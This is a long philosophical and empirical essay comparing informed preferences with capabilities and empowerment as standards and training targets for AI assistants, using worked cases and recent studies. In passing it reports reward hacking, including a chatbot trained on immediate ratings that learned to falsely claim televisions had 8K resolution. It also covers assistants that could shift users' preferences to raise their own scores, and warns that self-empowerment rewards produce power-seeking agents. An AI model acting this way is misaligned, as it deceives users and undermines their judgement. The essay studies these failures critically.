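Gabriel compares six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, and moral values. He doubts that informed preferences are enough, because a rational and well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others. He discusses capabilities under interests. He thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about which goals are rational, and notes that measures based on capabilities have gained some agreement across cultures.

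But he doesn't think a system should simply promote people's interests, because stealing may be in my interest, and knowing my interests isn't enough to weigh them against yours. He therefore treats harm to human interests as a rough limit on what AI may do, and looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. On this view, capabilities help rule out some behaviour but don't determine what an assistant should aim for.

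*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives capabilities a larger role. In its formal model, a person's resources, her own characteristics and the society around her determine which lives are open to her. Some of these lives are above the threshold on every capability. The model also includes her values, meaning her well-informed and considered view of how far each life would achieve her goals. London and Heidari separate these values from her everyday preferences, which may reflect only a passing desire.

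Suppose Ines runs a bakery and cares about the quality of her bread and about time with her family. One life is better than another by her values only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one, so her goals aren't added up into a single score. Long days would give her 8 for bread and 3 for family, and short days would give her 5 and 6. Neither life is better than the other, so both are among her best. Short days with chaotic accounts would give her 4 and 5, which is worse for both goals than ordinary short days, so that life isn't among her best.

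London and Heidari propose two conditions that a system must meet if its dealings with Ines are to be permissible:

- If she has a life open to her that is above the threshold on every capability, the system must not leave her without one.
- For each of her best lives, the system must leave her a life that is at least as good for every goal.

Accounting software that raised her short days to 5 for bread and 8 for family would meet both conditions and benefit her. Suppose instead that a system reorganized the bakery so that long days became impossible and every remaining life gave her 7 for bread and 9 for family. This would break the condition about her best lives, because no remaining life would give her 8 for bread. Many people would welcome that exchange, but under this model the system is not permitted to make it for her.

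The model also separates trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music while Ines's hands are full gives her a trivial benefit if music has little to do with her goals. A system benefits her meaningfully if it improves her central capabilities, above all by lifting her over a threshold, or if it improves her best lives by her own values. Once she is above every threshold, London and Heidari generally measure further benefit only by her values. Their framework therefore follows Nussbaum up to the threshold and informed preferences beyond it. It also gives little protection to options a person doesn't want. A system could close off evening classes that Ines doesn't value without breaking either condition, as long as she stayed above the thresholds.

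London and Heidari let a system override someone's choice only in rare cases. In their example, you are deep in conversation on a subway platform and step onto the wrong train, and a friend pulls you off. He may do this if he knows what you would choose on reflection, you are missing a fact, he has no time to tell you, and pulling you off does less harm than the mistake would. An assistant in a text conversation can nearly always state the missing fact, so it will hardly ever meet the condition that there is no time to tell you.

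An assistant can promote a capability by steering people into using it, or by making sure they have the opportunity and accepting a refusal. It has good reason to take the second approach, which Nussbaum's view also supports, since she leaves people free not to use what society owes them. On that reading, how much capabilities and idealized preferences still differ depends on the request.

### A learner who wants the work done for her

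Nadia has to produce a sales report every week, and she asks an assistant to write the spreadsheet formulas. It could teach her to write them instead. She knows that she would be stuck without the assistant, but she has thought about this and would rather spend the time on something else. Her actual preferences favour having the assistant write the formulas, and so do her idealized preferences, because she has already considered the relevant facts.

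Many people who ask for answers have probably not thought about it so carefully, and there is some evidence of what they may be giving up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people in all. In the better controlled of their two trials on fractions, 585 people did three easy problems alone and then eleven that grew harder. Some had an assistant that already had the solutions, and the others had a sidebar with worked answers they had already seen. The researchers then removed both without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of these, and the others solved 77 per cent. The assistant group also skipped more, 10 per cent against 7, but that gap could easily be chance.

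An earlier trial found a wider gap, 57 per cent against 74. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the assistant had probably helped some weaker people pass that test, so the two groups were not quite comparable.

In the later trial, 61 per cent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people chose how to use the assistant, and perhaps those who asked for answers cared less about the task. Their pay didn't depend on being right, so they had little reason to care. The session took only about 15 minutes, so we can't tell whether anyone lost a skill for long.

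Other trials have found both gains and losses. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. These students did 48 per cent better in practice than those without access, but 17 per cent worse in a later unaided exam. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin found a similar 17 per cent fall among 52 software developers who used AI while learning.

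*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. Students who could use AI while studying improved about a quarter more than the others on a test without it, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, but excluding the rule-breakers only reduced the gain. Access to AI didn't raise students' estimates of how much they knew. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of these trials. People who asked the assistant for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned, and those who had it produce the work tended not to, but again they had chosen how to use it.

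So an assistant that follows informed preferences has some reason to tell a learner about the trade-off and to ask what she wants if that isn't clear. It has no reason to withhold the formulas from Nadia. If the capability standard means offering a chance to learn, the assistant should write the formulas and mention that it can explain them. It would make her learn only if the standard means pushing. Liu and colleagues say that the best collaborators know when *not* to help, which is good advice for a tired student who wants to learn but not for Nadia.

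If a child has an assistant do all her arithmetic and never learns it, she won't have the option of using it later, so it isn't enough to offer to teach her and let her refuse. London and Heidari limit their model to adults who are competent to decide for themselves.

### A user who takes the first option

Tomas asks what to do about a sore back. The assistant could recommend only exercises, or list exercises, painkillers and a visit to a physiotherapist. Tomas always takes the first suggestion, and he would pick the exercises from the full list too. He prefers a short answer, and more information wouldn't change his choice, so his actual and idealized preferences both favour giving him only the exercises.

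The assistant should name the alternatives under the capability standard, because an option that Tomas has never heard of isn't really open to him. London and Heidari count information as one of a person's resources for this sort of reason. Even if the capability standard only requires the assistant to offer the alternatives, the two standards still differ on whether it should make the offer at all. But the difference only means that Tomas has one more sentence to read, and it disappears if he is choosing between two films, because nothing on Nussbaum's list is at stake.

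The difference also matters only when the assistant knows what Tomas would choose. Usually it doesn't, and then someone who goes by informed preferences will want it to list the alternatives too. Even with a long record of his choices, the assistant can't tell what he would have picked from several options if it has always shown him only one.

### A step that closes off later choices

Teresa has a place on a nursing course and asks an assistant to help with a letter giving it up so that she can run her cousin's shop. The college won't readmit her. An assistant that follows her actual preferences should write the letter, while one that follows her informed preferences should first make sure she knows that the decision is final.

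Informed preferences also give the assistant a reason to ask whether Teresa could defer her place, even without a list of capabilities. Kreps's formula gives value to an option that someone may later want, and within a year Teresa may want to be a nurse more than she wants to run the shop. If the college refuses and she still wants the letter, the assistant should write it, and a capability standard that calls for offering people options also implies this.

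London and Heidari's condition about best lives gives an odd result here if we read it literally. Suppose nursing and the shop are both among Teresa's best lives, as long and short days were for Ines. Once the college receives her letter, none of the lives still open to her is as good as nursing for every goal. If we blame the assistant for that, it is never allowed to help anyone make a final choice between two good lives.

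London and Heidari can avoid this because they apply the model to the options a person has before she chooses. Drafting the letter leaves both lives open, and Teresa closes one of them when she sends it. On this reading, it matters that Teresa makes that choice herself, so an assistant with access to her email should ask before sending this letter, even if she has told it to deal with the college and it is confident that she would approve. Someone who goes only by informed preferences might let the assistant send it without asking.

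The two standards differ more if the step would leave her permanently below the threshold. Suppose the job is abroad, and the contract lets the employer keep her passport and decide when she may leave. If she understood this and still wanted to sign, an assistant that followed her informed preferences would help her. London and Heidari's threshold condition would forbid that help if she could not get out again.

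### A contented user with nobody else to talk to

Walter is 70 and talks to an assistant every evening. He used to see friends, but they have stopped calling each other. He enjoys the conversations and doesn't miss anyone. Going by his actual preferences, the assistant should carry on as before.

An assistant that goes by Walter's informed preferences has a reason to raise the subject, because he may not have considered what will happen if he falls ill, or how much he used to like his friends' company. If he does consider this and says he has had enough of people, the assistant can then let the matter rest until something changes.

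Under the capability standard, it matters whether Walter *could* have company if he wanted it. If his friends would be glad to hear from him, he has that capability even if he doesn't use it. If they have died or moved away and he no longer knows how to meet anyone, he lacks a capability on Nussbaum's list, however content he is. The assistant then has a reason to help that doesn't depend on his wanting it. It could mention a lunch club or offer to help him write to an old colleague. It shouldn't limit how much it talks with him or lecture him, because that would be pushing him.

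This is the clearest real difference among the five cases, because Walter lacks an opportunity and an offer may help restore it. It is hard to say how often the assistant can repeat the offer before it becomes pressure. Laukkonen and colleagues would leave that to Walter. They approve of guidance when users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, and object when somebody else sets the goals. If Walter had asked in January for reminders to call his friends, the assistant could remind him in June. But people who have grown used to being alone are probably the least likely to ask for reminders.

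*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common such reliance is. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, severe reliance or dependency appeared in about one conversation in 2,500. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance showed signs that the user had no working support from other people. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had displaced friends or filled a gap that was already there.

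Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. They say their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. Walter doesn't count either if he sees his situation accurately and lives by his own values, even if he can no longer make a friend. Their test is much closer to informed preferences than to capabilities.

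### A user who wants help with a sacrifice

Farida, the police clerk, asks for help with the statement. She knows she will lose her job over it and still wants to speak. Both her actual and her informed preferences favour helping, whether or not a theory of welfare should count the end of the beatings as a benefit to *her*.

An assistant that pushed Farida toward capabilities might urge her to keep quiet, because her livelihood supports so many of the capabilities on the list. An assistant that only offered them would help with her statement and look for a way for her to speak without losing her job, perhaps anonymously or under a law that protects witnesses. Farida would want that too, so the two standards would no longer disagree.

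The two standards differ again if the sacrifice would put Farida below the threshold permanently. Suppose she also wants to give all her savings to the prisoners' legal fund, and could then never again pay for the insulin she needs. London and Heidari accept that some people value lives below the threshold, and that respect for them limits how far society may force them above it. They can't justify overriding Farida on paternalistic grounds, since she isn't missing any fact. Yet their threshold condition counts against helping her make the transfer. An assistant that went only by her informed preferences would help her make it, while one that followed the condition could still tell her how much she can give while keeping enough for insulin.

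### Comparing the answers

The last column compares idealized preferences with capabilities.

| Request | Actual preferences | Idealized preferences | Capabilities as an offer | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia wants formulas | write them | write them | write them and offer to explain | vanishes for an adult |
| Tomas takes the first option | name one | name one, if sure of his choice | name the others too | real but small |
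| Teresa gives up her place | write the letter | check that she knows it is final, then write it | the same, and let her send it | vanishes for the draft; real for a step that leaves her below the threshold for good |
| Walter talks to nobody else | carry on | raise it, then accept his considered answer | carry on and keep a way back to other people open | real |
| Farida gives her statement | help | help | help and look for a cheaper way | vanishes unless she ends up below the threshold for good |

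If the capability standard asked an assistant to push people toward more capabilities, it would disagree with idealized preferences in all five cases. If it asks the assistant only to offer options, the two standards disagree just about those that someone doesn't want or would knowingly give up for good. In most conversations, the choice between following actual preferences and following either of these standards probably matters more than the choice between the two.

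### Ratings and later judgement

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, and had an AI model flag those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users. In some of the conversations they describe, the assistant confirmed that a user was under surveillance, told users that their partners were toxic, or wrote messages for them to send word for word. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than they did conversations in general.

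The pattern reversed in conversations with signs that a user had acted against her own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't her own, which got fewer thumbs up than average. Some users had sent a message that the assistant wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". Defenders of informed preferences have this sort of gap between present and considered preferences in mind.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared ratings from different conversations rather than asking the same person before and after she acted. The classifier also often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so we should expect their ratings to be low. Someone who sent the message and was happy with it would probably not appear in this group. The data show that some people regret following the assistant, but not what share.

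The exception to the pattern may matter more. Users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, kept rating their conversations favourably. A later rating is therefore a poor substitute for an informed preference, because time alone doesn't correct a false belief. To learn these users' informed preferences, someone would have to tell them the truth and ask them again.

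Severe cases are rare. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 has the potential to seriously distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate and severe cases together make up roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. Anthropic researchers did much of this work, studying the company's product with its own model. They report that over 95 per cent of the model's classifications fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

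Anthropic also stresses that these users mostly asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?". Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If that desire survived good information and reflection, an assistant following informed preferences should usually go along with it. A capability theorist would still want the person to be able to form her own view, since practical reason is on Nussbaum's list.

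### The developers' own rules

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. This is the informed-preference answer to Nadia's request. Anthropic makes an exception when the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, but that exception is also based on what she wants.

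Anthropic's wording on emotional support is closer to Nussbaum's view. Anthropic wants Claude to give support while showing that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support, and doesn't make this depend on whether the person wants other sources. It also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. Neither idea refers only to the user's preferences.

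In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its rules, the Model Spec, on users' ties to the world outside the conversation. The section discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. This too protects something on Nussbaum's list, whether or not the user would endorse it. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

Under these rules, Claude gives Nadia her formulas because she would endorse the arrangement, while either company's assistant has a reason to care about Walter's friendships even if he doesn't. This fits the comparison of the five cases fairly well, since offering a capability differs most from following an informed preference in Walter's case. The rules are less clear about what an assistant should do once Walter has thought it over and asked it to stop mentioning his friends.

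## Which standard can serve as a training target

A developer who wants an assistant to treat Walter well has to turn that aim into something a training process can score. People's choices between answers don't show what they would want on reflection or what they will still be able to do after using the assistant, so developers who care about either need a measurable stand-in for it.

### Stand-ins for reflection

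In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a form of idealized preferences as a goal for AI. If you want a diamond and pick box A, but the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which you want box B. Yudkowsky thought a future superintelligent AI should extend this correction to all of humanity, working out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and acting where those wishes agree. Because this is still the ideal version of the preference theory, the objections to full information apply to it too. Developers also can't train on it, because nobody can observe what humanity would want under those conditions.

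A more modest approach is to inform the raters. When the underpaid worker has to choose between budgeting tips and an answer that mentions equal pay, the developer could explain the law to her first, or ask an employment lawyer to choose instead. The lawyer knows more about the claim than she does but has to guess how much she fears losing her job, so the lawyer's choice isn't her informed preference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, also point out that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal why a rater preferred one, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of her own taste or the public good.

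Another approach is to wait for the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot could see three products, each with a price and eight features, and the customer had to ask about the features. She had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy a product or leave. Her benefit was −1 if she bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid.

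Training the chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation raised the ratings but pushed the benefit to customers below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In the alternative, hindsight simulation, a larger language model predicts the result of the purchase, and the customer rates the chatbot after learning whether the product meets her requirement. The larger model doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted result by exaggerating.

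The researchers then tried both chatbots on 200 people. Right after the decision, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. Once buyers knew whether they had got what they needed, they rated them 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second.

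This is good evidence that later ratings correct false beliefs about how to get something. It is much weaker evidence about adaptation, because the researchers told participants what to want. People who bought nothing also received no further information, so they couldn't learn that they had missed a suitable product. Later ratings have the same weakness in ordinary life. A woman who stays away from the literacy class doesn't find out what it would have been like, and she may rate the advice to stay at home highly for the rest of her life.

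A developer could also use a model to simulate the reflection itself, by asking it what Lalita would say about equal pay after a year of thought and training an assistant on the prediction. Liang and colleagues already did part of this by having a language model play both the customers and the raters during training. The method would be inexpensive, but the developer could check the predictions only against people who really had reflected, and we know of few people like Lalita who have done so with equal pay actually on offer. The model would probably repeat what people who write about such women think those women should want. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, worry that as researchers replace human annotators with synthetic data and model judges, people may lose other ways of contesting the values that AI systems learn.

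Finally, a developer can write the standard down. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, and the developer trains on the results. A principle can refer to reflection directly, as Anthropic's rule on reliance does. But the model still has to predict what a user would endorse on reflection, so this is simulated reflection with better instructions. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such texts leave open what values are and how they fit together. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and developers to keep patching them.

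### Training on capabilities

The direct way to train on capabilities is to have a person or a model score how each answer affects each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. To follow Nussbaum, training would have to reject any answer that left the user below a threshold on any one of them, rather than simply add up the scores.

Capabilities are hard to use as a training target mainly because the grader sees the answer but not the user's circumstances. An answer that recommends a clinic widens a user's options only if she can get there. Answers to most requests also have no noticeable effect on any of the ten capabilities, so the list would not help the developer improve them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, and that an AI system would need to understand the items deeply to apply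 it.

Empowerment objectives avoid the list. They reward an AI system for keeping many future states within a person's reach, without asking which of them she wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 for a single agent, such as a robot:

E(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the agent's action, and *S*′ is the resulting state. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the resulting state. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing among the actions, so it measures the influence the agent *could* have. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that an agent can have this influence without using it.

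*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that the formula in effect counts the different states that the available actions can lead to. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number. For example, a woman in a room of three squares by three can stay put or step up, down, left or right on each turn. By the usual convention, walking into a wall leaves her where she is.

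| Where she is | Squares she can be on after one turn | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Corner, with a box blocking one way out | 2 | 1 |
| Corner, with both ways out blocked | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximized her empowerment would move the boxes away without needing to know where she wants to go. If it could carry her, it would also take her to the centre, even if she had gone to the corner to read. Empowerment depends on control as well as variety, so if the floor were so slippery that she landed on a random square whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero.

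Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of power closer to Sen's idea of capability, which they cite as their inspiration. For each of many possible goals, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. They apply an exponent to each probability (they suggest 2), add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Without the discount, someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has a power of log₂ *k*, so two certain goals give 1 bit. Four goals with an even chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours goals the person can rely on.

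Heitzig and Potham's measure also uses a model of how people actually behave, whereas Klyubin's takes the maximum over everything a person might do. If a woman can't understand a claim form, it gives her little power on their measure, but Klyubin's counts the power she would have if she could fill it in perfectly. Heitzig and Potham's measure thus expresses mathematically the capability theorist's point about conversion factors.

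### Language models that stop at the decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to assistants that complete programmers' code. These assistants often write a long passage that includes a wrong guess about what the programmer intends. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that when her next lines are predictable, writing them herself gives her little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write them and stop when she has a real choice to make.

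To train this behaviour without human ratings, the researchers took attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each one at a random point. A language model estimated how probable the text after the cut was. The researchers then trained the assistant to write only the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

In simulated tests on 554 problems, another language model playing the programmer solved more than twice as many problems with one of the assistants trained in this way as with the strongest alternative. A study of 18 people compared a trained assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's, and it interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person against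 333. More of them also found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be chance.

So it is possible to train a useful assistant on something other than ratings, at least for competitive programming problems. But the researchers judged it by how many problems got solved and what people preferred, not by what the programmers could do afterwards. Preferences also influenced the design. The total probability had to stay above about 80 per cent in the simulations, but only above about 6 per cent in the study with people, a setting the researchers chose because people in a pilot study liked it. And beginners' exercises are some of the most predictable code there is, so an assistant trained this way would do a beginner's homework for her.

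It also matters whose empowerment the formula measures. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies it to the AI agents themselves, and Ellis and colleagues report that the estimates closely track how well the agents do their tasks. The formula is therefore useful for testing an agent's abilities but dangerous as a training reward. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent.

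### One request with three different winners

Suppose Teresa is working in a hotel while she decides between the nursing course and her cousin's shop, and she asks an assistant what to do. The assistant could encourage her to take the shop, advise her to start the course, or help her ask the college to hold her place while she tries the shop for a year.

Suppose a simulator estimates a 70 per cent chance that nursing would suit her. For a later rating, it shows her how her choice turned out and how she would have got on as a nurse. The last column shows how many of three lives (nursing, the shop and the hotel) are still open to her after a year, converted into bits by Heitzig and Potham's rule.

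| Answer | Rating today | Later, if nursing suits her | Later, if it doesn't | Average later rating | Lives still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shop | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 2 (1 bit) |
| Start the course | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 2 (1 bit) |
| Defer and try the shop | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 (1.58 bits) |

An assistant trained on today's ratings would recommend the shop, one trained on later ratings would recommend the course, and one trained to keep options open would recommend deferring.

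The two targets disagree here only because the simulator predicts with fairly high confidence what Teresa will want. If the chance that nursing suits her were below 60 per cent, deferring would have the highest average later rating too, which is Kreps's point about flexibility. The later rating also depends on what the simulator shows her. If it shows her only the life she chose, she won't know what she missed by not becoming a nurse, and the shop's average rises to 4, the highest of the three options.

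The count of options depends on how the designer divides up Teresa's possible lives. Suppose the college refuses to hold her place, so that the shop and the course tie at 1 bit each. If the designer counted running the shop in eight different streets as eight separate lives, taking the shop would leave nine lives open and score 3.17 bits. The assistant would then recommend the shop for a reason that has nothing to do with Teresa. A list of important capabilities is meant to prevent this problem, which is the same one raised by the bangles in forty colours.

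### Who decides what counts

Every target requires somebody to make choices that Teresa doesn't make.

| Target | What the developer can record | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after the outcome | real or simulated verdicts | the raters, and whoever chooses the delay and what to reveal |
| Simulated reflection | a model's prediction | whoever trained the model |
| Written principles | whether a grader thinks an answer complies | the developer |
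| Capability list | effects that a grader expects on the user's options | whoever wrote the list and set the thresholds |
| Empowerment | states or goals within reach in a model of the world | whoever built that model and chose the possible goals |

The best argument for ratings is that they leave the most up to the people affected. But a developer usually trains one assistant for everybody, and people want different things from it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. The most common request was truthfulness, at 49 per cent, and hardly any other value was requested by as many as a quarter of respondents. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views.

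These quick answers averaged about 40 words, so they aren't informed preferences. The two people who sorted a sample of them into values agreed only moderately. Some of the differences between answers might shrink with reflection. A single score learned from everyone's choices would blend the differences that remain, so a person who wants sources would get an average of what everyone calls truthful.

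### What happens under hard optimization

Training tends to find whatever raises the score, including things the developer didn't intend. Hindsight ratings reward outcomes that look good at the moment of rating, so if the simulator looks one year ahead, advice that causes harm in the third year can still be rated highly. If the simulator wrongly predicts that expensive televisions are reliable, an assistant can also get higher ratings by steering customers toward them, although it never affects the prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that a simulator's errors don't matter much because the assistant can't influence them by what it tells the user.

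Empowerment fails in a different way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that having a lot of power to attain goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but having a lot of empowerment doesn't guarantee power to attain goals. Suppose an assistant could give someone buttons that open any one of eight doors or a panel that controls ten lamps. The doors give her 3 bits of empowerment. The lamps can make 1,024 patterns, so they give her 10 bits. An assistant maximizing empowerment would choose the lamps even if nobody has ever cared which are on.

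They also consider rewarding an assistant for how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal, but this target can give a perfect score even if she never attains the goal. Suppose the assistant rewires the buttons so that each opens the wrong door. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out which room she wanted, but she never gets into it. They conclude that only measures based on attaining goals give any guarantee, and they don't claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective by itself. An assistant trained on an objective based on attaining goals can also game the choice of which goals to count.

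Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment disempowered a bystander. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52 per cent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it left the user worse off on average. Heitzig and Potham respond by giving more weight to people with less power. Ratings usually come from the person who asked, so the bystander gets no weight.

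### Whether the assistant can move the target

A person's preferences can change while the assistant is learning to satisfy them. Suppose Walter rates his evenings with the assistant 3 out of 5 because he compares them with evenings with friends. If he stops missing his friends, he might rate the same evenings 5. Training on his ratings would then reinforce whatever made him stop missing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier work on this incentive in recommender systems, which can score better by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, which might supply later ratings. But those ratings will partly reflect how the assistant has already influenced the user.

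Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, discuss a model by Micah Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences as well as the world around her. Each training method then favours her preferences at a particular time. Imitation learning favours the preferences she showed early on, and reinforcement learning from human feedback favours those she has after the interaction. Carroll's group also considered accepting only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might have. This standard is very cautious, and Kanwal and Tran think it would often recommend doing nothing.

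Kanwal and Tran propose that the system improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within several limits. One is reflective endorsement, which they define from the person's standpoint at the end of the period. This wouldn't protect Walter by itself, since a man who no longer misses his friends may endorse the year in which he lost them. They therefore also limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. The system also mustn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and the less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

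The limit on influence is the most useful of these for Walter and the least useful for Jayamma. It would protect the attitudes she learned from her household along with everything else she cares about. Kanwal and Tran accept that how people would have developed anyway is an inadequate baseline when their lives already involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Somebody then has to decide which changes are improvements, which brings back the dispute about filtering preferences. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure a shift in them, and how much shift to allow.

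Persuasion changes a person's empowerment less easily than it changes their preferences. Walter's ability to see his friends doesn't increase when he stops wanting to see them, so an assistant trained to expand his capabilities gains nothing by reconciling him to being alone. This is the strongest reason to prefer capabilities as a training target, and it matters most for an assistant that talks to the same person for years.

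But the advantage depends on how the developer measures empowerment. Ellis and colleagues estimate it from what a person is likely to write. If programmers came to write more like their assistant, more of their code would be predictable, and an assistant retrained on that code would learn to write even more of it for them. Ellis and colleagues trained once on a fixed set of programs, so their experiment couldn't show whether this happens.

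### Standards fitted to the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think both sides ask the wrong thing of an assistant. They argue that people's preferences change too much and depend too much on context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They would align it with the ideal of a *good assistant*, and more specialized systems with the standards of their roles. The people affected would negotiate those standards. Doctors already work in a similar way. They should tell a patient about a treatment she probably won't want, and she may refuse it.

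This would change what developers ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse judging whether an answer meets a particular norm with preferring it overall. A developer could ask "Does this answer mention the other treatments?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" Raters could often agree on the first question even when they disagree on the second, so role standards are easier to observe than informed preferences. They are also harder for an assistant to shift in conversation, because Walter doesn't set them.

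Under hard optimization, the likely failure is an assistant that meets every norm but is little help. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly think that training only to avoid harm can produce systems that follow rules without being wise. The idea of a role also doesn't determine what an assistant owes Walter once he has asked it to stop mentioning his friends. People negotiating the standard would have to decide whether his considered wish should prevail, with some arguing from what he prefers and others from what he can do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a fair way to reach a decision while people still disagree about welfare.

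Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, go further and want to change how AI systems represent values. A preference records that someone put her career before her relationships, but not whether she did so from ambition or because of pressure from others. Their "thick models of value" would record what a person cares about, why, and how it connects to her other values. In one of their examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant infers that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

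Edelman and colleagues regard laundered preferences and meta-preferences as improvements that still depend on judgements from outside the preference framework, such as what counts as full information. This is close to Nussbaum's criticism of Harsanyi, but they don't adopt her list of capabilities. They compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say. A thick model would exclude addictions and passing fads but leave people free to hold any value that most people would recognize as legitimate.

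This probably would not give the capability verdict in the hardest cases. Devotion to family is a recognizable value, so a thick model might accept the neighbour's belief that a good wife eats last. To object, Edelman and colleagues would have to appeal to what she would endorse after further deliberation, which is an idealized preference, or to the pressure she grew up under, which Khader's definition of adaptive preferences already covers. A thick model would at least record her reasons, so somebody could see what she was giving up and ask her about it.

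The 2026 papers agree more about the problem than about the solution. Building on criticism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Smart and colleagues examined 94 widely cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Kanwal and Tran welcome the layered picture of values in *Full-Stack Alignment* but consider it largely descriptive because it provides no training mechanism. Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and list few existing implementations.

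Role standards are closer to practical use, because a developer can train on answers to narrower questions with much the same methods as before. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also noticed that people often want one behaviour by default and another on request. A choice between two answers can't express that distinction, but a written standard can, for example by requiring the assistant to mention other treatments unless the user has asked it not to.
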